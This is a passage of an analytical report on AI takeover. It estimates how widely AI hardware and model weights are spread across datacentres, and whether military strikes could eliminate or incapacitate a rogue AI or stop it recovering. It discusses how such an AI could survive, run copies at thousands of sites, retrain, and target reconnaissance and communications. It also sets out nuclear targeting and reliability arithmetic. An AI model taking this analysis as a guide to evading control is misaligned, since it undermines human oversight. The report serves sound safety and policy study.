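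Lidin and colleagues report that the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, compared with about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1. Each round had 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, using 14 bits for each number and its position, which shrinks the update 146-fold. For 72 billion parameters, that is still about 2 gigabytes per participant. Downloading the updates of 19 others at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second would take around ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than that or the 70 seconds covers only part of the exchange. With a ten-minute wait, the chips would have computed about two thirds of the time, which is still enough to finish a run.

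Memory is a harder obstacle to scaling up distributed training than bandwidth. In DiLoCo, every participant must hold the entire model and its training state, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model the size of V4 Pro would need 26 terabytes, or 23 H200 servers, per participant, although a single server can run the finished model. The Pluralis run relaxed this requirement by splitting the model into stages on different machines, but only for a model with 8 billion parameters.

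Nobody has shown that thousands of isolated servers could together train a frontier model, and the largest attempt falls short by a factor of several hundred. An AI that had survived a strike might invent better methods, but it might not need them. A single medium site with 10,000 H100e could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, nearly as many as Llama 3.1 405B took, without sending anything over the internet. An AI that still had its own weights could also improve them, which takes less computation than training from scratch. States that want to prevent recovery should therefore worry more about surviving medium sites than about servers in university basements.

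### Why inference can be almost anywhere

Copies of a finished model have no gradients to average. Each reads its own weights and serves its own users, and if one stops, the others keep running. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) relies on this independence to estimate the world's inference capacity by modeling one rack and multiplying by the number of racks.

The rack has 72 closely linked Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory in total. The model is Kimi K2.6, which is open-weight and has a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the rack works most efficiently with about 870 simultaneous users. After adjusting for the inefficiencies in real tests, Epoch AI estimates an output of 400,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, the rack's input and output text totals a little over 100 megabits a second. A good home connection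 can carry that, while the two training sites needed 1.6 terabits a second.

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025, and 21,000 of a newer version with more memory. Each could hold a copy of even a 10-trillion-parameter model. The racks are grouped at far fewer sites, but each copy runs independently of the other racks.

Inference can run almost anywhere, so companies choose where to run it for commercial reasons. Cloud companies offer models from datacentres on several continents because nearby users get quicker answers, some customers have to keep their data in a particular country, and a site with spare power is useful wherever it is. Much inference also runs at the giant sites because most of the chips are there.

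### The developers' fleets

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent probability intervals, how much hardware five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | Interval | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
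| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo that credits it with 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about two large campuses |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generators and many other workloads, but most of it could run a language model.

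OpenAI's figure is the most reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks it against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure depends on an estimate that a competitor gave its own investors. Google's and Meta's figures are hard to estimate because each company's advertising and recommendation systems use the same kinds of chip as its AI lab. DeepMind's share of Google's working hardware could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. For SpaceXAI, the documentation's median is 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the figure in the announcement.

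There is no equally careful estimate for late 2026, but all the evidence suggests much larger fleets. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips provide more computing per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, to over 5 million H100e. Anthropic rented an entire SpaceX campus of about 280,000 H100e in May 2026, and an Amazon campus it uses grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would bring Anthropic's total to nearly 1.7 million. After its parent company's deal with Anthropic, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million left for its own use by mid-2026.

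Knowing how much hardware a developer uses therefore reveals little about where that hardware is. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use, so a list of buildings they own would miss almost all of it. The campus that SpaceX rented out switched from one frontier developer to a rival without anyone moving a chip. But rented hardware can still be concentrated in one place. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon campus held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, some 40 percent of Anthropic's total.

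### What the fleets spend their time on

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, or nearly 900,000 H100e for each. Research had a larger share in 2024. Research includes training, but the final run that produces a released model uses only a small part of the research computing. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research capacity in 2024 went to experiments, and finds the same pattern at other labs.

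Experiments take so much compute because a developer tests many ideas before committing to a large training run. Researchers train small models to compare designs, repeat promising tests at larger sizes, and abandon most of what they try. Few of these jobs need a whole campus, and different ones can run at different sites. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100e could simultaneously do dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

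If the site of the current final run were destroyed, the AI would lose that run and perhaps some months of work. It could still train, since most of the research fleet would be doing other work, some of it at other sites. But to improve itself, an AI needs hardware for experiments as well as for the final run. If it lost 90 percent of its research hardware, it might still manage one large run, but it would have very little left for finding out what that run should be. Progress would slow down long before it became impossible, so a state that wants to prevent recovery has to decide how slow progress must be to count as no recovery.

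Reinforcement learning makes training even less dependent on big sites. The model attempts many tasks, and the software strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. Only the part that updates the weights needs tightly linked chips. The copies of the model making the attempts only need to receive updated weights from time to time.

### Closed models on other companies' computers

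Closed weights are kept in more than one place. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for this equals up to roughly 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. That would be as much as 435,000 H100e on top of OpenAI's 1.74 million. If a copy took 40 chips, as in the 10-trillion-parameter case, that much hardware could hold more than 10,000 copies. Amazon has begun to offer OpenAI's models as well.

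Anthropic's Claude models are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI infers from revenue figures that serving Claude through these companies used about 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025, or around 120,000 H100e. Anthropic pays for this hardware, so its total already includes it, unlike the Microsoft figure for OpenAI, which is not part of OpenAI's total.

A cloud company needs a model's weights on its machines to serve the model. Several operators therefore already hold the weights of the leading closed models, in every datacentre where one of them serves the model and presumably in backups too. Developers and hosts can restrict and encrypt these files to make them hard for a thief to use, but encryption doesn't reduce the number of places an attacker would have to destroy, because the machines that serve the model must be able to read it. The developer and the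 cloud companies put the AI in many places as part of their business, so it doesn't have to escape from a laboratory to get there.

The public doesn't know how many datacentres serve each closed model. An estimate of what it would take to eliminate one of these models should at least include every site that hosting companies use to run it, not only the developer's largest campuses.

### One set of chips, two uses

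The same buildings can be used for training and inference. A developer can switch the chips it controls between serving customers and research, and Epoch AI notes that third-party hosting differs because the developer lacks this control. After a takeover, an AI that also controlled the hosting companies' hardware would not be limited by hosting contracts. It could run inference at any surviving site that could hold a copy of the model, and train there as far as the site's size and network links allowed.

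| | Training a frontier model | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | About 10,000 H100e to produce a new large model in a few months, less to improve an existing one | One server for V4 Pro, perhaps five or more for the largest closed models |
| Need for fast links | Very high within each group of chips; high between groups, though DiLoCo reduces it greatly in small tests | High within a copy, almost none between copies |
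| Number of places | A few large sites, several of which may share one run | Every site that serves the model, including other companies' clouds |
| Ease of moving | Hard, because it takes another large and well-connected cluster | Easy, because it takes a copy of the weights and enough memory |
| Standard of success it bears on | No recovery | Elimination, and incapacitation because inference does the AI's daily work |

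## How many sites hold the world's AI hardware

Any site that can hold a copy of a model can run it, whoever owns the building. How much a limited strike could remove therefore depends on how many such sites exist and how much of the world's hardware the largest ones contain. Epoch AI keeps a public list of large AI datacentres. These five had the most computing capacity on 30 November 2026:

| Site | Owner | H100e | IT power |
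|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Together | | 4,851,000 | 4,419 MW |

The full list had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. With cooling and other overhead, the total was 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The top five sites had 28 percent of the listed IT power.

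New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's latest. Sites therefore rank differently by power than by H100e, and the two measures also grow at different rates.

The list also changes quickly. On Friday 27 November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites, put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e, and did not have Prometheus in the top five. By Monday, the top-five total had risen by 11 percent, or 360,000 H100e. That much hardware could not have been installed in a weekend, so most of the increase probably came from new information about chips that were already there.

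### The world total

Converting these numbers into shares requires a world total for the same date. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long operators take to install new chips. The delivery figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers the main designers' dedicated AI chips since 2022. It does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference so far because most of the stock is less than two years old.

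Dividing the hardware at the five largest sites in November 2026 by the December 2025 total overstates their share, because the sites have had eleven more months to grow. The result is 24 percent of everything delivered, or 30 percent of the 16 million running.

A total for late 2026 has to come from extrapolation. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5 percent of the total for five chip designers. That makes the total about 4.5 million. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, or 26 percent per quarter. At that rate, the first three quarters of 2026 added 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million:

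20 + 5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 = 41.8 million H100e delivered by the end of September 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarizes a November 2026 analysis and reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Deliveries stood at about 16 million in September 2025, so if the analysis covers the following twelve months, the total would be about 41.6 million.

Some of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis from June 2026, used a world total of 20.2 million H100e for 31 March. Chipmakers had delivered about that many by the end of December, so the lag between delivery and operation seems to be about one quarter. With that lag, the hardware running at the end of November was what had been delivered by the end of August, or about 39 million H100e. The total would be 30 million with a six-month lag and 49 million with no lag.

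Epoch AI's coverage estimate leads to a similar total. On 6 November, Epoch AI estimated that the listed sites held 45 percent of the world's running AI capacity. The list then had roughly 15 gigawatts of IT power, which is 15 to 16.5 million H100e at 1,000 to 1,100 H100e per megawatt, close to the average for the top five. Dividing by 0.45 gives a world total of 33 to 37 million H100e, and the extrapolation from sales gives 36 million for the same date. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI calculated the 45 percent from its chip sales data.

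So 39 million is a reasonable working figure for the end of November, with a range of 30 to 50 million. At 39 million, the largest site holds about 4 percent of the world's AI hardware, and the five largest together hold about 12 percent (10 to 16 percent across the range). All 99 listed sites together hold a little over 40 percent.

Real AI hardware is far less concentrated than in the invented world at the start of this report, where 10 sites held 82 percent of it. An attacker who destroyed the five largest real sites would leave the AI with seven eighths of its hardware. Destroying all 99 sites would still leave about 22 million H100e, more than the world had running at the end of 2025.

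### How Epoch AI measures a site

The reliability of these shares depends on how Epoch AI finds and measures the sites. It finds them through company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images, and works out their capacity from images, building and air-quality permits, and company statements. Each site has a single owner or operator, so a company's campus counts as one site however many buildings it has, and three companies with neighbouring buildings in a business park count as three.

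Power is usually the first thing Epoch AI can estimate. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment has to be about as large as the computers' power demand:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat.

Epoch AI then converts power into chips. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. For Nvidia chips, it takes the power of a whole server from data sheets and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. A server of eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so with the added 14 percent each chip needs 1.43 kilowatts, or about 700 chips per megawatt. Newer Nvidia chips give about 1,200 H100e per megawatt.

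Epoch AI estimates that its power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, but large errors do happen. When it first applied its cooling tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be a different type of cooler. Errors in the estimates for individual sites partly cancel out across 99 sites, as long as they don't all go in the same direction.

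Missing sites are a larger source of error. The 45 percent coverage estimate has a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent, which implies a world total of about 20 to 55 million H100e. The low end is hard to believe, because chipmakers had already delivered 20 million a year earlier.

Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it expects to have missed many below 100 megawatts. It also accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, to make the list more balanced. The world's 99 largest sites must therefore hold at least slightly more AI hardware than the 99 listed.

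In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's capacity. Coverage reached 26 percent in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent across 86 sites in September. Most of the increase came from Epoch AI adding sites to the list, so it doesn't show that AI hardware was rapidly moving into a few places.

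### The other half

About 22 million H100e are at sites that are not on the list. Chinese secrecy can explain only a small part of this gap. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If those shares still hold, the United States has about 28 million H100e. Even if every listed site were American, more than 11 million of the unlisted H100e would be in the United States, compared with about 4 million in all of China.

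Most of the missing hardware is therefore probably in ordinary datacentres that nobody has tried very hard to hide. These include smaller cloud regions, older campuses that now hold some AI servers, and halls rented in other companies' buildings. A satellite image may show such a building clearly without revealing that two of its ten halls contain accelerators.

The number of these sites depends on their size. The 94 listed sites outside the top five average 120 megawatts each, or very roughly 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so the ones it has missed are probably smaller on average. If they average half that size, 22 million H100e would fill about 370 sites. If they average a tenth, it would fill about 1,800. Adding the 99 listed sites extends the cumulative share to the whole world:

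| Sites, roughly from the largest down | H100e | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 4% |
| 5 | 4.9 million | 12% |
| 99 | about 16.5 million | about 42% |
| 350 to 1,300 | about 31 million | 80% |
| 500 to 1,900 | about 39 million | nearly all |

The last two rows are guesses about unlisted sites and treat them all as equal in size. Some are much larger than others, so an attacker with a perfect list could reach 80 percent with fewer strikes than the table shows. An attacker with only the public list would run out of sites at 42 percent.

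Counts of other kinds of datacentre are of the same order of magnitude. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identifies more than 350 publicly announced projects since early 2021 for campuses above 100 megawatts. Some of these may never open, and not all are for AI. Still, the world is unlikely to have several thousand large AI sites if companies have announced only a few hundred campuses this large, of any kind, in five years.

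These numbers matter most for the no-recovery standard. A site with about 10,000 H100e can train a new large model in a few months, and on these assumptions nearly all the sites in the table would be at least that big. To destroy them all, a state would have to hit between 500 and 2,000 sites, compared with 110 in the invented world.

### China and other countries

China has less of the world's AI hardware than its reputation suggests, but outsiders know much less about where it is than they do about hardware elsewhere. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about Chinese infrastructure is generally scarce.

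China's total AI hardware is easier to estimate than the number of sites that hold it. The New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*, put Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two figures add up to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the 20 million delivered worldwide. About a third of China's total was therefore smuggled in, and the owners of those chips have reason not to disclose their location.

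Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few that outsiders have examined closely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts in November 2026, up from 19,000 H100e in mid-2025, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. Its current capacity was 7 percent of Colossus 2's when Epoch AI published the report, and is 5.5 percent after the late-November revision of Colossus 2.

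Horinger has only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Estimating Chinese sites' computing capacity from their power supply, assuming American efficiency, would therefore overstate it by a factor of about two and a half.

Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.8 million H100e, enough to fill 22 sites the size that Horinger is today. Horinger and one large Alibaba site together held about 85,000 at that date, less than 5 percent of the total. The rest could be in a few dozen large sites or several hundred small ones. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large datacentres in China in 2023, along with 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres. Most of the 633 must contain mainly ordinary servers, since 1.8 million H100e spread evenly over them would come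 to fewer than 3,000 each. But any of them could have a few racks of accelerators, so an attacker trying to destroy all the hardware would have to find out which ones do.

The estimates for other countries are rougher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about European AI policy, assumes that Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Malaysia has at least two large sites, one of which ranked fifth in the world by IT power in the list of 27 November. Data on individual clusters give proportions similar to the customs data. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters, puts the American share at 77.6 percent and the Chinese share at 10.8 percent. It probably overstates the American share, because American companies publish more about their clusters than Chinese companies do.

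About 70 percent of the world's AI hardware is therefore in the United States. Surviving American commanders would have most of their targets on their own territory. Russian, Chinese, French or British commanders would have to fire at a nuclear-armed country whose surviving forces might not understand why they were being attacked.

### Few owners, many places

People who call AI hardware concentrated often mean that a few companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government could therefore regulate most of the hardware by dealing with five companies. But the number of owners is a poor guide to how many buildings a missile force would have to hit. Ownership doesn't settle which country the chips are in either, because the large American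 cloud companies commonly build abroad, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Google is an example of how different the two kinds of concentration can be. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and roughly 4 million H100e of Google's share was running. Epoch AI's data from June 2026 include eleven Google sites that had AI hardware running at the end of 2025. Together they held about 940,000 H100e, an average of 85,000 each. The largest held 210,000, about 5 percent of Google's running total. More than three quarters of Google's running capacity was at other sites. If those sites were about the same size on average, there would be another 36 of them.

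SpaceXAI is at the other extreme, with two campuses holding about 550,000 of the roughly 615,000 H100e it used at the end of 2025. An attack on those two sites would have removed nearly 90 percent of its hardware, while an attack on Google's two largest listed sites would have removed less than a tenth of Google's. Estimates based on the most famous campuses may therefore be accurate for a particular company's AI but badly wrong for an AI that can use all the world's hardware.

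### Places with a single server

The smallest installations hold almost none of the world's AI capacity but could make up most of the sites. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs one server with eight H200s, and thousands of universities, hospitals, banks, government agencies and start-ups could plausibly own such a server. No public list of them exists, so their number has to be estimated from assumptions about chip sales.

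Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters is too coarse for counting sites. Visuals for Humans counted 786 clusters in it, of which 482 had a confirmed location and performance data. The database goes back to 2010, so it includes obsolete machines, and some clusters are at the same large sites that Epoch AI lists elsewhere. It would not include a university department's only server. The data do show a shift from public institutions to industry, whose share of the tracked machines' performance had grown from 40 to 80 percent in figures Epoch AI published in 2025.

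Sales figures put an upper limit on the number of sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, both excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives similar figures of 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Seven million chips would fill 875,000 eight-chip servers, so there could be no more than 875,000 sites, even if every server were in a different building.

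The real number is far lower, because most of the servers are in large datacentres. The estimate below assumes that some percentage of the chips went to small installations with a handful of servers each:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips in small installations | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Servers in small installations | 8,750 | 26,250 | 87,500 |
| Average servers per place | 5 | 3 | 2 |
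| Small installations | 1,750 | 8,750 | 43,750 |

The assumed shares of chips in small installations are guesses, but ownership limits how high they can go. The five largest owners had 71 percent of world capacity, and the other 29 percent includes SpaceXAI, specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and nearly everything in China. If a tenth of all chips were in small installations, they would make up about a third of that 29 percent, which seems too high. The low end of the assumed range is harder to rule out.

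Including the 500 to 1,900 larger sites, about 2,000 to 45,000 places in the world could run a copy of V4 Pro, with 10,000 as a reasonable middle guess. The invented world also had 10,000 single servers, so its count for elimination was about right, but its count for incapacitation was much too low.

The sales figures stop in October 2025 and leave out China, so they undercount today's servers, probably by a lot. But they also include many Hopper servers that contain H100s, and a single H100 server is too small for V4 Pro. Nvidia has never published how many of its Hopper chips were H200s.

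The count also depends heavily on the model. If a copy needs five linked H200 servers, as a 10-trillion-parameter model might, most small installations couldn't run one, and the number of sites probably falls to a few thousand at most. By contrast, the $10,000 server that ran DeepSeek-V3 from ordinary memory contained hardly any AI hardware. If one slow stream is enough to count as a working copy, the estimate has no useful upper limit, because sales of AI chips can't be used to estimate where such machines are.

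### Is the hardware becoming more concentrated?

Epoch AI found that the record for a single site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because each new generation of chips also does more computation per watt.

The largest site is slowly gaining share of the world's computing capacity, if recent trends hold. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold per year, while world capacity has grown 2.6-fold. The largest site's power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold per year, but that rate isn't comparable with the 2.6-fold growth because one measures power and the other computing.

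Shares can also be worked out for particular dates, using the sites' histories in Epoch AI's June 2026 data for the first two rows and the late-November list for the third:

| Date | Largest site, H100e | Five largest, H100e | World total, H100e | Share of the largest | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 470,000 | 1.65 million | 16 million | 2.9% | 10% |
| End of March 2026 | 690,000 | 2.11 million | 20.2 million | 3.4% | 10% |
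| End of November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 4.85 million | 39 million | 3.8% | 12% |

The capacity of the five largest sites nearly tripled in eleven months, and their share rose by about two percentage points. At the end of 2024, the five largest known sites held about 360,000 H100e, around 7 percent of a world total of perhaps 5 million. That figure is less reliable because the list leaves out most older sites, some of which may have been among the largest at the time.

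Even the small rise in 2026 could be an artefact of the table's assumption that operators always take three months to install new chips. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it took only weeks. If other operators also sped up, more of the recent deliveries were already running in November, the world total was closer to 49 million, and the top five still held 10 percent.

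The largest site's share of the world's capacity will probably fall for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the world's capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold per year, it will reach about 100 million H100e by November 2027, and Colossus 2 would hold 1.5 percent of that if it stayed the same size. In the June data, Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. At that growth rate, Hyperion would hold a little over 3 percent of the world total, about the same share as the largest site held in early 2026.

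The dates in these projections tend to slip. The same data projected that Prometheus would reach a million H100e by October 2026, but it had 770,000 at the end of November. A delay of a few months at one campus changes the largest site's share more than a year of the underlying trend, so a single year's change is weak evidence of that trend.

The world's stock of AI hardware is getting much larger and perhaps slightly more concentrated. Destroying the five largest sites would remove about a tenth of the total, about the same share as in 2025. But the hardware outside those sites more than doubled in under a year, so the attacker's position is getting worse if the AI needs a fixed amount of hardware to run its armies and factories.

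## How a count of sites becomes a count of targets

Epoch AI lists 99 sites, and 500 to 1,900 sites may hold nearly all of the world's AI hardware. Each site in these counts is a piece of property. Someone planning to destroy the sites would count aim points instead, and would need more weapons than aim points because some weapons fail.

### From sites to aim points

The number of aim points depends on the damage radius, the distance within which an explosion does the damage the attacker wants. As an illustration, six sites lie along a straight road in an invented valley. Five are single buildings with different owners, at kilometres 0, 1.5, 3, 9 and 10. The sixth is a campus of ten buildings, spaced 500 metres apart from kilometre 25 to kilometre 29.5. The damage radii in this example are also invented.

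| Damage radius | Aim points for the five single buildings | Aim points for the campus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 km | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 500 m | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One building | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The same six sites can require 2 aim points or 15, depending on the weapon. An attacker needs fewer aim points than there are sites when using a large nuclear weapon, and more when using drones or conventional missiles. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's energy, so a bomb eight times as powerful reaches only about twice as far. The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would reach much further than the blast, but its effects are harder to predict.

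The radius also depends on whether the attacker wants elimination or incapacitation. Starting a fire that closes a building for months is easier than wrecking every server in it, so an attacker who wants elimination has to assume a smaller radius for the same weapon.

### How Cold War planners merged targets

American planners did this conversion on a large scale for their first unified nuclear war plan. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, starts from more than 80,000 potential targets in a catalogue called the Bombing Encyclopedia. The planners cut these to 3,729 installations they considered essential to attack. Many stood close together, so the planners placed each aim point, which they called a "desired ground zero", where one weapon could destroy several installations. That left 1,060 aim points,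 or one for every 3.5 installations. An official history gives 1,043, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute.

Assigning several weapons to each ground zero then raised the count again. With at least 14 hours to prepare, the United States would have launched 3,267 weapons, about three for each ground zero. Merging had divided the count by 3.5 and this step multiplied it by 3.1, so the plan had nearly nine weapons for every ten installations. With only 15 minutes' warning, about 1,700 weapons would have been ready. The ratio of weapons to installations was higher in later plans. A 1971 attack option described by the National Security Archive used 3,200 weapons against 2,100 installations.

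Large areas each needed many aim points. On a target list from the 1950s, also published by the National Security Archive, Moscow had 179 ground zeros and Leningrad had 145.

The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), an outside study of the planning process as it worked by then, lists "grouping installations into aimpoints" as the step between choosing targets and assigning weapons. For each aimpoint, planners recorded the location, hardness, defences, priority, urgency and required damage. They chose targets from a database of 150,000 to 160,000 military sites worldwide, of which about 2,500 were on the nuclear list. The study puts the main option against Russian nuclear forces at 1,000 to 1,200 targets. Its own simulation of such an attack used about 1,300 warheads.

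The 1961 merging ratio doesn't apply directly to AI hardware. Soviet installations were clustered around cities and airfields, while developers build the biggest AI campuses wherever they can get land and electricity, often far from one another, so these would probably merge very little. Small installations in universities, hospitals and offices would merge much more, because most are in cities. If the 8,750 small installations in the middle estimate merged at the 1961 ratio, they would come to 2,500 aim points. Most of these would be in the middle of cities, where some survivors of the original attack might still be living.

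### The arithmetic of reliability

A missile may fail to launch, miss, or meet a working air defence. If one weapon destroys its target with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then *n* weapons destroy it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that one weapon succeeds | One weapon | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
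| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The Cold War plan required at least a 75 percent chance of getting a weapon to each target, and the finished plan averaged 85 percent. Planners wanted 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the United States, as Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) explains, so some ground zeros got two or more weapons. If each weapon works 70 percent of the time, reaching 75 percent takes two weapons and reaching 95 percent takes three.

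Even 95 percent is a low standard for elimination. If an attack destroys each of *M* targets independently with probability *D*, as before, the chance that all *M* are destroyed is *D*^*M*.

| Chance of destroying each target | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With 100 targets and *D* = 0.95, the attacker should expect about five to survive. If the targets are sites of equal size, the AI keeps about 5 percent of its hardware. Suppose the AI is incapacitated when no more than 20 of the 100 sites survive. The attack then has less than a one in ten million chance of failing to incapacitate the AI, but a 99.4 percent chance of failing to eliminate it. Incapacitation depends on the fraction of targets that survive, which becomes more predictable as the number of targets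 grows. Elimination requires destroying every target, so each additional target makes it less likely. An attacker who can incapacitate the AI therefore can't expect to eliminate it by adding a few more missiles.

With *p* = 0.9, using four weapons on each of the 2,500 merged aim points would give a 78 percent chance of destroying every aim point. That would take 10,000 weapons, and all the nuclear-armed states together own about 12,000 warheads.

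An attacker who can see the results of the first salvo needs far fewer weapons. Suppose each weapon has a 95 percent chance of destroying its target, and the attacker fires one at each of 100 sites, then one more at each of the five or so that survive. This takes about 105 weapons instead of 200 and gives the same 78 percent chance of destroying every site. But the attacker needs working satellites or aircraft to find out what survived, and working communications to order the second salvo. An AI that had prepared its attack well would presumably have targeted both.

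All of these figures assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but real failures often share a cause. A design fault can affect every missile of the same type, and a broken communications link can keep a whole fleet from receiving orders. Shared causes make elimination more likely but incapacitation less certain. In the extreme case, 100 strikes have a 95 percent chance of all succeeding and a 5 percent chance of all failing. Each strike still succeeds 95 percent of the time, but the chance of elimination rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent, and the chance of failing even to incapacitate the AI rises from less than one in ten million to one in twenty.

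Extra weapons don't help if every weapon aimed at a target would fail for the same reason, such as a wrong location. Three weapons that each work 80 percent of the time have a 99.2 percent chance of destroying a correctly located target. If 2 percent of the locations on the list are wrong, the chance falls to 97.2 percent, and even a hundred weapons per target couldn't raise it above 98 percent. With three weapons per target, the chance of destroying all of 100 targets drops from 45 percent to 6 percent.

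### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf datacentres

A well-documented attack on Amazon's datacentres shows what happens to the buildings and to the work inside them. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides its datacentres into 39 regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but within 100 km of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work.

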